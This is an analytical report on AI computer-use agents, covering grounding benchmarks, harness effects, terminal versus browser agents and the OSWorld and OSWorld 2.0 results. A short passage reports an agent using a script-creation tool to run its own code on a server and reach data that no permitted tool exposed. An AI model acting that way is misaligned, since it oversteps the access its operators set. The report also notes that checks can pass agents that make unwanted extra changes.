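The best-known test of grounding on professional software is ScreenSpot-Pro, published in 2025. It contains 1,581 instructions for 23 professional applications, including programming tools and design software, and the targets fill on average less than 0.1% of the screen. A model answers correctly if the point it chooses lies inside the target's rectangle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, reports 87.3% for Mythos 5 working from the image alone. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported 82.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79.5% for Opus 4.7, although it changed the prompt wording before testing Mythos 5.

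Zhang and colleagues doubt that these scores measure what matters most. ScreenSpot-Pro is hard partly because of its very high resolutions and the specialised software knowledge it requires, and people also get many of its items wrong. Every item requires only a single click. When they gave GPT-5.4 nearly 200 tasks in a Windows virtual machine, misplacing the pointer was the largest source of failure in office work, and the failure rate was far higher for complicated actions than for simple clicks. They wrote a test of 206 items that includes selecting text, dragging the corners of table cells and tracing outlines in photographs. Models' scores on this test agreed more closely with their scores on whole OSWorld tasks than scores on the older tests did.

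*UI-Vision*, by Nayak, Jian and colleagues, had already reported similar weaknesses in July 2025. Its test uses recordings of people working in 83 desktop applications. Even UI-TARS-72B, then among the strongest models for this work, had trouble with professional software, spatial reasoning and dragging.

Dragging is the clearest weak spot. The model has to give two positions, where to press the mouse button and where to release it. In June 2026, Bout and colleagues at the AI developer H Company published a test of dragging with 2,000 examples. The tasks are highlighting text, selecting spreadsheet cells, resizing or rotating objects on slides, and moving sliders. All the leading general models they tried, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored below 30%. Dragging is fairly common in computer tasks, since 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks needed at least one drag in a successful run.

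Having to hit two targets is unlikely to explain such low scores on drags. A model that hits 87% of small targets would hit two in a row about 76% of the time if the errors were independent. A shortage of training examples is more plausible. Earlier collections of drags held 161,000 and 20,000 examples, compared with 13 million screen elements available for practising clicks. Bout and colleagues generated 3.5 million drag examples and trained a mid-sized open model from the Qwen family on them. It then beat every leading model on their test.

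The win is partly so large because of how the test is marked. When you widen a box by dragging its right edge, the result is the same if the pointer drifts up or down, but the test accepts only endpoints close to one standard position. The training examples follow the same convention, so the trained model learned which of several equally good answers the test would accept. The margins for resizing and rotating are also tight, at 2.5% of the object's size either way. In real use, an agent could look at the result and drag again. But the convention affects only resizing and rotating, and the leading models also did badly overall.

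Zhang and colleagues found that the variety of training examples mattered as well as the quantity. They generated about 50 million examples covering buttons, text, tables, drawings and photographs, and adding new kinds improved a model's general skill more than adding more of one kind. Their 4-billion-parameter model beat all the open models below 32 billion parameters that they tested. This result and the one on dragging are the best evidence for the training view, because the researchers changed the data and the skill improved.

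### How much the harness matters

Some of the improvement in agents' scores has involved no training. Anthropic first reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed 79.6% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, according to Steel.dev. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gives 85.4% for the same model. The test has 361 tasks, so the difference is about 21 tasks, or more than a quarter of the earlier failures.

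Anthropic attributes the difference to two changes in the harness. It fixed a fault in Claude's zoom tool that appeared when the model batched zooming with other actions. It also raised the limit on what the model could write in one turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. A model that reasons at length can presumably use up 16,000 tokens before it writes an action. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed, but it concluded that it had been underreporting its models' OSWorld performance generally.

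Mythos 5 scored 85.0% with the revised harness, slightly below the older Mythos Preview's score when it was retested. Without that retest, Mythos 5 would have looked 5.4 points better than the older model at using computers.

Scores also depend on the number of steps allowed. Steel.dev lists OpenAI's first computer-use model at 32.6% on the original OSWorld with a limit of 50 steps, while OpenAI announced 38.1% with a different limit.

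Grounding scores also depend on equipment. Anthropic tested its models on ScreenSpot-Pro with and without tools for cropping images and running Python code.

| Model | Image alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.5% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.3% | 93.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87.3% | 90.7% |

Tools added 13.7 points for Mythos Preview but only 3.4 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had shrunk the images for Mythos Preview to at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side, while Mythos 5 could take up to 2,576. It is probable that cropping restored detail lost in the shrinking, and that some of Mythos 5's lead without tools came from sharper images.

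*DRS-GUI* (2026) describes a similar gain from a tool that searches the screenshot region by region. The tool substantially raised the ScreenSpot-Pro scores of several open models without further training.

Such gains don't fit well with either explanation of why agents lagged. If a better zoom tool and a longer output limit can remove a quarter of the failures, then some of what looked like a missing skill was a limitation of the harness, which has nothing to do with evolution or practice. A rising score alone is therefore not evidence that training works. Experiments that change only the training data and keep the harness fixed are more informative.

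### Whether practice carries over to unfamiliar software

The main objection to the training view is that an agent may learn the programs it practised on and little else. Software varies enormously, as Su stresses, and nobody can build a practice copy of all of it. Xie and colleagues give the example of an agent that knows how to adjust brightness in Photoshop, where the command is under Image and then Adjustments. In GIMP, a free image editor, the command is in the Colors menu, so the agent may understand the request and still look in the wrong place.

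Changes in appearance alone can lower a model's accuracy. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) varied how the screens looked in 390 grounding examples. UI-TARS-1.5, which scores 89.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test of ordinary interfaces, lost 56 points. The paper's explanation is that models had learned to look for a shape, colour or position, such as a white rectangle near the top, without connecting it to what the control does. Light retraining on varied examples did not help on average, and 25,000 examples did more damage than 6,500. Zhang and colleagues used millions, so the result is weaker evidence against training on a large and varied collection than against a quick fix.

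Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model only on their invented applications, then tested it on the real programs in OSWorld. It solved 57.0% of the 244 tasks, up from 41.4% before training. Training the same model on attempts from OSWorld's own programs raised its score to 61.5%, so practice on invented software gave about three quarters of the gain from practice on the real programs. Practice on OSWorld's programs gave about half of the possible gain on the invented applications.

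The gains varied widely between programs. In the Chrome browser, the model went from solving 13 of 46 tasks to solving 27. In LibreOffice's spreadsheet, it went from 13 of 47 to 15, although practice on OSWorld's own programs took it to 21. Because the invented collection also included browsers and spreadsheets, the test shows that skill can carry over from one browser to another, but it provides little evidence about kinds of programs the agent has never encountered.

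Jin and colleagues also tried existing models on 120 tasks in their invented applications.

| Model | OSWorld | Invented applications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 70.8% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 79.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.6% | 38.3% |
| EvoCUA, 32 billion parameters | 67.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 44.3% | 10.8% |

EvoCUA's score halves on the invented applications, but Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, also loses about 33 points. EvoCUA leads it by 23 points on OSWorld and by 24 on the invented applications. The new tasks may simply be harder for models of this size, which would explain the drop without the overfitting that critics expect.

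The strongest general models had mixed results on new software. GPT-5.4's score held steady, but Seed 2.1 Pro, which had the highest OSWorld score of the models Jin and colleagues tested, lost almost 20 points. GPT-5.4 may have benefited because a closely related model wrote the invented applications and may have followed conventions familiar to both. That wouldn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only about 8 points.

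An agent can also learn about a new program when it needs to use it. Xie and colleagues built a tool that searches YouTube for tutorials on the task, uses the subtitles to choose one or two, and turns them into written notes on the steps and controls. The notes raised the OSWorld scores of three agents by 4.5 to 7.5 points without retraining, a larger gain than GPT-5.4 got from the written menu paths in the test by Zhou and colleagues. The notes also describe what the controls look like, and some of the agents were probably less familiar with the software than GPT-5.4 was.

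Practice in the new program itself also helps. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on Android phones in which further training on an unseen app improved agents' performance in that app. It also proposes letting the agent collect its own practice attempts there. A company could do the same with a test copy of its in-house software. That would be a reasonable answer to the objection for software that a company controls, but much less so for websites that change without notice and can't be copied or reset.

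## The case that agents can do without the screen

Some researchers think agents mostly don't need to click, whereas explaining their poor clicking by evolution or thin training assumes that they do. These researchers see the screen as an interface for human eyes and hands, and think a machine that writes text and code should operate software through text and code.

In *Andy Arditi's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, AI researcher Andy Arditi argues that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are powerful because they can control a computer, not because they can write programs. He writes that controlling it through screenshots and clicks "doesn't play to the strength of LLMs [large language models]: text".

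### Training data, clicks and cost

Language models have learned from far more text and code than from recordings of people using a mouse. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to build office agents around a terminal, since code and API requests are close to what models have trained on most.

Commands also take fewer steps. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a comparison by Microsoft researchers, gives the example of booking a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent with access to the calendar's API can do it in one call, while an agent using the screen has to open the calendar, find the day, fill in the fields and save. The difference grows when work repeats. Changing a field in 50 records at six clicks each takes 300 clicks, any of which can go wrong. With commands, the agent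 can write one loop, although a mistake in it would affect all 50 records.

Taking fewer steps also reduces how much the model has to read. In the simplest harness, the model rereads its whole history before each step, so if every step adds *k* tokens, it reads *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. Twenty steps that each add a 1,196-token screenshot require it to read about 251,000 tokens, while ten commands that each return 300 tokens of text require 16,500. Real harnesses reduce the difference by deleting old screenshots, and developers often charge less for repeated input. Text can also take more tokens than a screenshot, for example when the agent reads the accessibility tree of a crowded page.

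The argument from training data could weaken with time, because developers can collect more screen data. A reply to Arditi's post predicts that the command line won't be dominant in a year, because models will be good enough to use the interfaces that already exist. The argument from the number of steps doesn't depend on training, because even an agent that never misses a button needs more steps to click through 50 records than to run one loop.

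### Three kinds of agent on 729 office tasks

Bechard and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow tested these arguments on 729 tasks: 330 on ServiceNow's own platform for managing IT support and equipment, 192 on GitLab, which hosts software projects, and 207 on ERPNext, which handles invoices, stock and staff records. The tasks included creating a support record, filtering a list and ordering a laptop with particular software. The researchers reset the platform before each task, and a program checked the outcome on the platform itself.

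They compared three kinds of agent, each running on the same four models:

- The catalogue agent chose from a fixed list of MCP tools, with 83 for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext.
- The web agent operated the platform's website in a browser.
- The terminal agent typed commands, which were mostly requests to the platform's API.

The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

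| Model | Catalogue | Web | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

With three of the four models, the web and terminal agents were about equally successful. Their scores differed by at most 1.2 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points for a test of this size. Only Gemini did clearly better in the terminal. Web agents cost more than terminal agents with every model, from about twice as much with GPT-5.4 to nearly eight times as much with Gemini.

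Two smaller models with downloadable weights gained more from the terminal. Gemma-4-31B completed 46.1% of tasks in the terminal and 25.0% in the browser, and Qwen-3.6-27B completed 54.5% in the terminal and 34.8% in the browser. So a model doesn't have to be one of the best at coding to benefit from the terminal.

The study gives mixed support to the argument from training data. In one experiment, Bechard and colleagues let the terminal agent keep notes between tasks. It wrote 25 files about ERPNext, the least common platform, and only 2 about GitLab, probably because the model already knew GitLab's API. Yet the terminal agent did worst relative to the web agent on GitLab, trailing it with all four main models. If familiarity with an API decided the outcome, the terminal agent should have done best there.

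The notes mostly recorded pitfalls, such as an ERPNext setting whose name suggests the opposite of what it does. With them, Sonnet's success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and its cost on ServiceNow fell by 44%. Su doubted that general-purpose agents could master an unfamiliar platform without learning on the job, and this is a modest example of such learning without retraining.

Official documentation was less reliable, and on ServiceNow it lowered Sonnet's success rate from 73.6% to 67.3%. In one laptop order, the agent followed the documentation by adding the item to a cart and checking out, which dropped the software options the user had asked for. Without the documentation, it found a single request that placed the order correctly.

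### Why fixed catalogues did worst

One task was to order an iPad Pro. The catalogue agent found the product but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket. The web agent reached the product page but got lost among the pages embedded in it. The terminal agent made several faulty requests, then saved the order details in a file, tried other API addresses and placed the order. It cost roughly a tenth as much to run as the web agent.

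The missing tool was typical. Bechard and colleagues used popular free catalogues unmodified, and the catalogue had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, such as ordering products, reading charts or creating hardware records. Zhou and colleagues gave screen and command agents the same 440 desktop tasks and likewise traced much of the command agents' shortfall to gaps in their commands.

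Missing tools explain only part of the catalogue agent's lower score. On the 444 tasks that all three agents could in principle do, Sonnet's catalogue agent completed 51.6% and its terminal agent 72.7%. The tools were also too rigid. For example, a tool for creating a support record might accept only a few of the dozens of fields that the platform's API accepts, so the agent can't do a task that needs one of the others. The catalogue agent did best on ERPNext, whose seven tools can create, read or update any kind of record.

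To test this explanation, the researchers gave Sonnet and Opus one general tool that could send any request to the platform's API, but no terminal and no files. Sonnet completed 73.5% of tasks at $0.15 each and Opus 79.2% at $0.25. These scores are about the same as the terminal agents', at roughly a quarter of the cost for Sonnet and a fifth for Opus. The agents therefore did well on these tasks because they could send any request, and the terminal added little. Its advantages, such as looping over many records and keeping large results in a file, would matter more in bigger jobs.

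A narrow catalogue of tools didn't always restrict the agent either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the catalogue agent used a tool for creating scripts to run its own code on the server and reach data that no other tool exposed. Bechard and colleagues conclude that companies should limit what an agent's account can do, because limiting its list of tools is a weak safeguard.

### Where the browser did better

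Bechard and colleagues also split the tasks into 18 categories. When results were averaged over the four main models, the web and terminal agents differed by more than chance in seven categories.

| Category | Web | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow: creating records | 67.0% | 89.0% |
| ServiceNow: sorting lists | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| ServiceNow: ordering products | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| ERPNext: several linked steps | 57.0% | 71.0% |
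| ServiceNow: acting as another user | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| GitLab: following, inviting, starring | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| GitLab: looking up information | 74.9% | 67.6% |

The terminal agent did better where it had to build a request with many details. The web agent did better where the website offered a single button or had already calculated the answer, such as a count of someone's contributions. An administrator can switch to acting as another user in two clicks, but the platform stores the switch in the browser session, and no terminal agent found a way to reproduce it.

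On ServiceNow, Sonnet's terminal agent solved 55 tasks that its web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Always choosing the right agent for the task would have raised the success rate to 89.1%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because two runs of the same agent would also succeed on somewhat different tasks. When the researchers gave Sonnet both tools, it used the browser for most of its actions and scored 72.1%, no better than with either tool alone. Opus chose between the tools better and reached 83.0%, up from 79.1% with the terminal alone.

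These results don't show that agents can do without the screen in general. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple, mostly needing a handful of requests on a single platform, and all three platforms have good APIs. The web agents also had an easier job than a screen-only agent, because they could read each page's structure as text and click a control by naming it. The researchers left clicking by coordinates switched off, so the study compares two ways of using text and doesn't test clicking by sight.

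Neither kind of agent was dependable enough to run unsupervised. Each type of ServiceNow task came in ten versions, with different names and values. Opus's terminal agent completed 79.1% of the ServiceNow tasks, but it got all ten versions right for only 40.6% of the types. The checks also tested only for the requested result, so an agent that made an extra, unwanted change could still pass.

### Microsoft's comparison

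Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft compared agents that use APIs with agents that use the screen on nine points, including speed, reliability, security and upkeep, by reasoning rather than experiment. They judged API agents faster, more reliable and easier to restrict, since a company can set permissions for each kind of request. Agents that use the screen can work with any program that has a graphical interface, and a person can watch what they do, but a redesigned page may break them.

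They therefore recommended APIs where stable, well-documented ones exist. They recommended the screen for old or proprietary software without an API, for checking what a page looks like, and for work such as drawing and animation. Many jobs need both. In their example, a bank's agent checks a customer's credit score through an API, then clicks through the customer database, which has no API.

In 2025 the Microsoft researchers defined an API agent as one that picks from a predefined set of functions, and they thought this limit made it more reliable. But in the ServiceNow results, Bechard and colleagues' catalogue agent, which fits that definition, did worst. Their terminal agent wrote its own requests, which gave it much of the flexibility that the Microsoft researchers had attributed to using the screen, though it still couldn't do anything the platform's API didn't allow.

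### Wrapping ordinary programs in commands

Zhang and colleagues expected coding assistants to make APIs easier to create and maintain. Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *CLI-Anything*, describe a University of Hong Kong project that tries to do this for ordinary programs (CLI stands for command-line interface). They argue that if a program can check work, a program can often produce it too. Spreadsheets, slide decks and video timelines are all structured files, so building them by moving a pointer adds an unnecessary step.

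This argument is strong for tests of computer use, which usually check the saved file or the program's settings. It is hard for such tests to include work that a person must judge by eye, such as designing an attractive poster. The tests may therefore make commands look more sufficient than they would be in a design studio.

To wrap a program, the builder first finds the engine behind its graphical interface, the format of its files and any scripting commands it already has. The builder then writes commands that use these, save a record of the project, keep an undo history and reply in a structured format. The tests must run the real software and inspect its output. Finally, the builder adds instructions that agents can read and lists the wrapper in a shared catalogue.

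Blender, a free program for 3D modelling, was a fairly easy case because it already accepts Python scripts. Its wrapper has 53 public commands, including ones to add a cube, bevel its edges and place a camera. The commands edit a text description of the scene, which the wrapper translates into a script. Blender then produces the image without opening a window.

The card game *Slay the Spire II* was harder, because its useful information exists only inside the running game. Yang and colleagues wrote an add-on that runs there and reports which of 15 kinds of decision the player faces. An agent can then send one of 24 actions, such as playing a card. For some of these actions, the add-on triggers the game's own buttons, so the model doesn't have to click them.

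By June 2026 the project's catalogue had 83 entries, made up of 65 wrappers written by the project or contributed to it and 18 existing command-line tools. Agents made about 88% of the recorded calls to the catalogue. The project has not measured whether agents complete more tasks with the wrappers than with the screen.

Yang and colleagues accept that some programs expose too little to wrap, and that some creative decisions require judging the result visually. Without a screen, an agent also has to run a check to catch errors that a person would notice at once, such as a blank file from an export that the program reported as successful. Only five of the wrappers could produce previews for an agent to look at.

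### Looking only when necessary

In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that controlled Android phones through a command channel for developers and never saw the screen. Phones seem the least promising place for this approach because people operate them almost entirely by touch. To delete a video, one agent listed the files, removed the right one and listed them again, while a screen agent needed seven steps.

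Claude Code with Opus 4.7, using commands instead of the screen, completed 71.8% of tasks on a test called AndroidWorld. The best screen agent the researchers ran completed 69.3%. The comparison gives commands an advantage, because the screen agents used much smaller models. One screen agent also has a published score of 77.6%, though the researchers could not reproduce it. The researchers' hand-checked commands solved 103 of the 116 tasks. The other 13 included reading receipts in photographs, drawing freehand and recording sound. Fewer tasks might be possible on an ordinary phone, since Zhang and colleagues note that system operations often need administrator rights.

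*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), which Yu Su co-authored, describes a harness that gives the model a terminal as its only way to act. The model can request a screenshot when it needs one, and can send mouse clicks through terminal commands when a program offers no better way to control it.

Unlike Bechard and colleagues, they compared their terminal agent with one that chose click positions from screenshots. Both agents used GPT-5.4. On 300 tasks on live websites, the terminal agent completed 88.1% and the screenshot agent 83.4%. Both completed about 90% of the easy tasks, but on the hard ones the terminal agent completed 88.8% and the screenshot agent 76.6%. On a set of 200 longer browsing tasks, the terminal agent completed 77.5% and the screenshot agent 33.5%.

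Lu and colleagues also ran 105 of the 108 long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a June 2026 test. The partial score is the share of checks passed on each task, averaged across tasks, and full completion is the share of tasks on which every check passed.

| Model and harness | Partial score | Full completion | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, published result | 47.5% | 13.9% | $16.1 |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 63.2% | 25.7% | $10.1 |
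| GPT-5.6 Sol, published result | 62.7% | 27.3% | $13.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CUAWright | 67.9% | 27.6% | $4.4 |

With the newer model, full completion hardly changed, and the main gain was lower cost. A price cut accounts for some of the saving, but at the old price the task would still have cost only $5.7. The harness also differed from the usual one in letting the agent save notes and write small tools for itself in a folder of files. Without that folder, GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score fell to 55.5%, below the published result, so terminal access alone did not produce the gain.

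## How fast agents have improved at using computers

OSWorld provides the longest record of agents' progress. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the test in April 2024. Each task consists of an instruction and a virtual machine running Linux, with free programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP installed. Agents may work through the screen, with commands or both ways. In one example from Epoch AI's review of the test, the agent has to fill the background layer of a picture in GIMP with green without changing the object in front, which takes six actions. One of the longest tasks, marking students' multiple-choice papers against an answer key and recording the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the machine is in the right state, regardless of how the agent got there.

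When XLANG Lab released OSWorld, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. Even 12% overstates what agents could do at the time, because about 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature, and an agent passes these by saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore have scored about 8%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a month later, scored about 5%, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

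### The repaired test

XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 working hours checking the tasks before release, but still collected about 300 reports of faults over the next 15 months. Shopping and car-hire sites had begun to block automated visitors. An internet speed-testing site had removed the export button that one task depended on. Other tasks were ambiguous, such as one that asked for a green background without specifying the shade. About ten people spent two months on repairs, and XLANG Lab published the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. They mostly changed the checking programs rather than the tasks, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable.

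Laboratories had also been running their own copies of the test, and some had changed tasks in ways that raised their scores. XLANG Lab therefore began running other developers' agents itself and publishing the results, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces. All the agents in the table below worked from screenshots, without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code, and had up to 100 steps per task.

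| Model | Date of result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first computer-use model | July 2025 | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Holo3 (H Company) | April 2026 | 80.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

The failure rate fell from 58.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, to 14.0% for its Fable 5, released in June 2026, halving about every six months. Robots have improved at handling objects much more slowly, which counts against the idea that using screens is hard for AI for the same evolutionary reasons.

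Developers' own measurements are close to XLANG Lab's. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, which sites such as Future Humanism (2026) presented as the moment a general model overtook people. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 85.0% for Fable 5. R&D World (2026) lists that score beside 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

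Agent S3, a harness from the company Simular, had passed the human figure three months earlier, in December 2025. It scored 72.6% by trying each task ten times and keeping the attempt it rated best. With a single attempt, it scored 66.0%.

Harnesses like this once made a large difference. In July 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 23.0% of the tasks by itself. It solved 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, an earlier Simular harness, also from screenshots and without running code. If S2.5, like Agent S2, used a separate model to choose where to click, o3 could probably work out what to do in many tasks that it couldn't carry out with a mouse. But the harness did other things too, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better clicking.

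The harnesses' advantage has since shrunk, as the leading models now do most of what harnesses used to do for them. In July 2025 the best harness scored about 17 points more than the best model working alone (60.8% against 43.9%). By August 2026 the best harness, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which could run code, scored 90.2%, about 4 points more than Fable 5.

o3 did far better than GPT-4o at using computers, even though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for that. XLANG Lab took this as a sign that general gains in reasoning carry over to computer use, which would make training on computer tasks only part of the reason for the rise.

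### Who the people were

The 72% human success rate comes from college students, whose median time was two minutes per task. A significant number of tasks took them about 15 minutes, and Epoch AI suspects they spent much of that time learning programs they had never used, such as GIMP. The original study did not analyse their mistakes, but Epoch assumes they came from a mixture of vague instructions, low motivation and broken tasks.

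People who use LibreOffice every day would presumably score higher than the students did in 2024, and the same students might score higher on the repaired test. XLANG Lab kept the 2024 figure when it relaunched the test, so GPT-5.4's 75% on repaired tasks is being compared with the students' score on the unrepaired ones. The comparison is good evidence that agents caught up with casual users on short tasks in unfamiliar software, but it doesn't show how agents compare with people who know the software.

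### What else an OSWorld score measures

One Epoch AI reviewer went through every task, and a second checked a sample. They found that about 15% of the tasks, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line, need only a terminal. In another 30% or so, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with a script. For example, an agent asked to fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the value above can edit the file with a few lines of Python instead of clicking and dragging.

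Agents can sometimes run code even when their harness gives them no tool for it. Epoch found models downloading Python packages for editing spreadsheets in this situation. An agent that can only use the screen can still open a terminal window and type commands into it.

Some of the progress could therefore be progress at scripting. Claude Sonnet 4's 41.4% could have come entirely from the 45% of tasks that need little clicking. But even if GPT-5.4 solved all of those tasks, it must also have solved at least (75 − 45) / 55, or about 55%, of the others to score 75%. For Fable 5, which scored 86.0%, the minimum is about 75%. The early scores are therefore weak evidence of screen skills, but the later ones are too high for scripting alone to explain, provided that Epoch's judgement of which tasks need the screen still holds for today's models.

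About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which Epoch considers a normal rate for such tests. Some errors make a task too hard. In one task, the agent has to find hire cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a time of noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. Other errors make a task too easy. In one, a user wants to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet that is at 260%, and the checker accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Because some errors raise scores and others lower them, 90% isn't a firm limit, but scores near that level may depend on guessing what a faulty checker accepts. This test therefore can't show whether an agent has reached the 95% that Su wants for unsupervised use.

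Many instructions are also vague. One asks the agent to align a text box to the right, and Epoch's two reviewers disagreed over whether that meant moving the box or the text inside it. Working out the more likely meaning is useful in office work, but it is a different skill from operating software.

The test also keeps changing. The July 2025 repair affected most of the instructions, and by the time of Epoch's review XLANG Lab had rewritten about another 10%. Another 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, where a redesign can make a task impossible. Repairs tend to raise scores without any change in the agents, so comparisons with 2024 are the least reliable. Small differences between recent models are also unreliable. With 361 tasks and a score around 85%, chance alone gives a standard error of nearly 2 points, and Holo3's two official runs had a standard deviation of 2.2, so the 1.6-point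 difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 could be noise.

### A test with longer jobs

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published *OSWORLD 2.0*, a separate and much harder test of 108 jobs. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as a task in the first test. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per job.

One job is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial in a PDF file, work through an old-fashioned reimbursement website, find the right amount among messy receipts, and trace the order through an email account and a bank account. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes the task. The agent can resolve one inconsistency in the records only by asking the user, who is simulated by a program that answers from a fixed set of facts.

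XLANG Lab designed the new test to avoid the weaknesses of the old one. It built its own copies of 31 web services, such as email, banking and team chat, so no outside company can redesign them or block the agent. Two people completed each job to confirm that it was possible. XLANG Lab then ran several leading agents on the jobs to look for loopholes, such as a checker that would accept a driving route when the user had asked for a walking one.

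Some features limit how far the results apply to real offices. A small group of trained annotators devised about 90% of the jobs, learning about the professions from online tutorials, manuals and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but cost too much to do on a large scale. Another AI model judges the parts that a program can't check, such as whether an email suits the occasion, which make up 11.5% of the total score.

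Jobs have about 27 checks on average, and a job counts towards full completion only if it passes all of them. Some sources call this measure "strict" or "binary". Epoch AI uses it in its charts, while developers mostly announce partial scores, which also give credit for unfinished jobs and are much higher.

The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the jobs. Completed jobs account for 20.6 points of the partial score, and the remaining 34.2 points come from the other 79.4% of jobs, so Opus 4.8 passed about 43% of the checks on average on jobs it failed to finish. The usefulness of this partial work depends on the job, since half a set of slides may save someone an hour but half an expense claim may be worth nothing.

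### Scores since June 2026

XLANG Lab released a revised version of the test in August 2026. Developers have since used different parts of it, and Anthropic has changed it further, so a table of results needs a column for the version used.

| Model | Version of the test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026, all 108 jobs | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026, offline jobs only | 65.7% | – |
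| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026, offline jobs only | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026, offline jobs only | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026, altered by Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The three middle rows come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, and can be compared with one another. They cover only the jobs that work without internet access. The announcement gives only partial scores for this test, so GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% can't be compared with the 20.6% or the 41.7% in the last column.

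Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Steel.dev notes that the company changed the jobs and the grading for its run, using Opus 4.8 as the grader, and that the result isn't directly comparable with scores under the official settings. The 5-point gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra therefore doesn't show which is better. Full completion rose from 20.6% to 41.7% in about two months, but an unknown share of that rise comes from the changes to the test rather than from progress.

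An agent can also get a high partial score while finishing few jobs. Simular reported a partial score of 73.0% for its agent Sai, slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but Sai fully completed only 28.25% of the jobs, at $15.70 per job. Simular helped write the test and measured its own agent.

Scores also depend on how many steps an agent is allowed. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores for Claude Opus 4.7 of 20.3% with 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7%, 49.5% and 49.5%. GPT-5.5's score was more than twice as high with 150 steps, but the two were nearly level with 500. Much of the difference is probably because GPT-5.5 could batch several actions into one step, while Opus 4.7 ran without batching and needed more steps for the same work.

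Yutori last updated that list on 3 September, and it has no entry for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do have results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work that OpenAI counts among its measures of computer use. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it, against 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. In November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much to run, and beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. That would put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 at about 59%. Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

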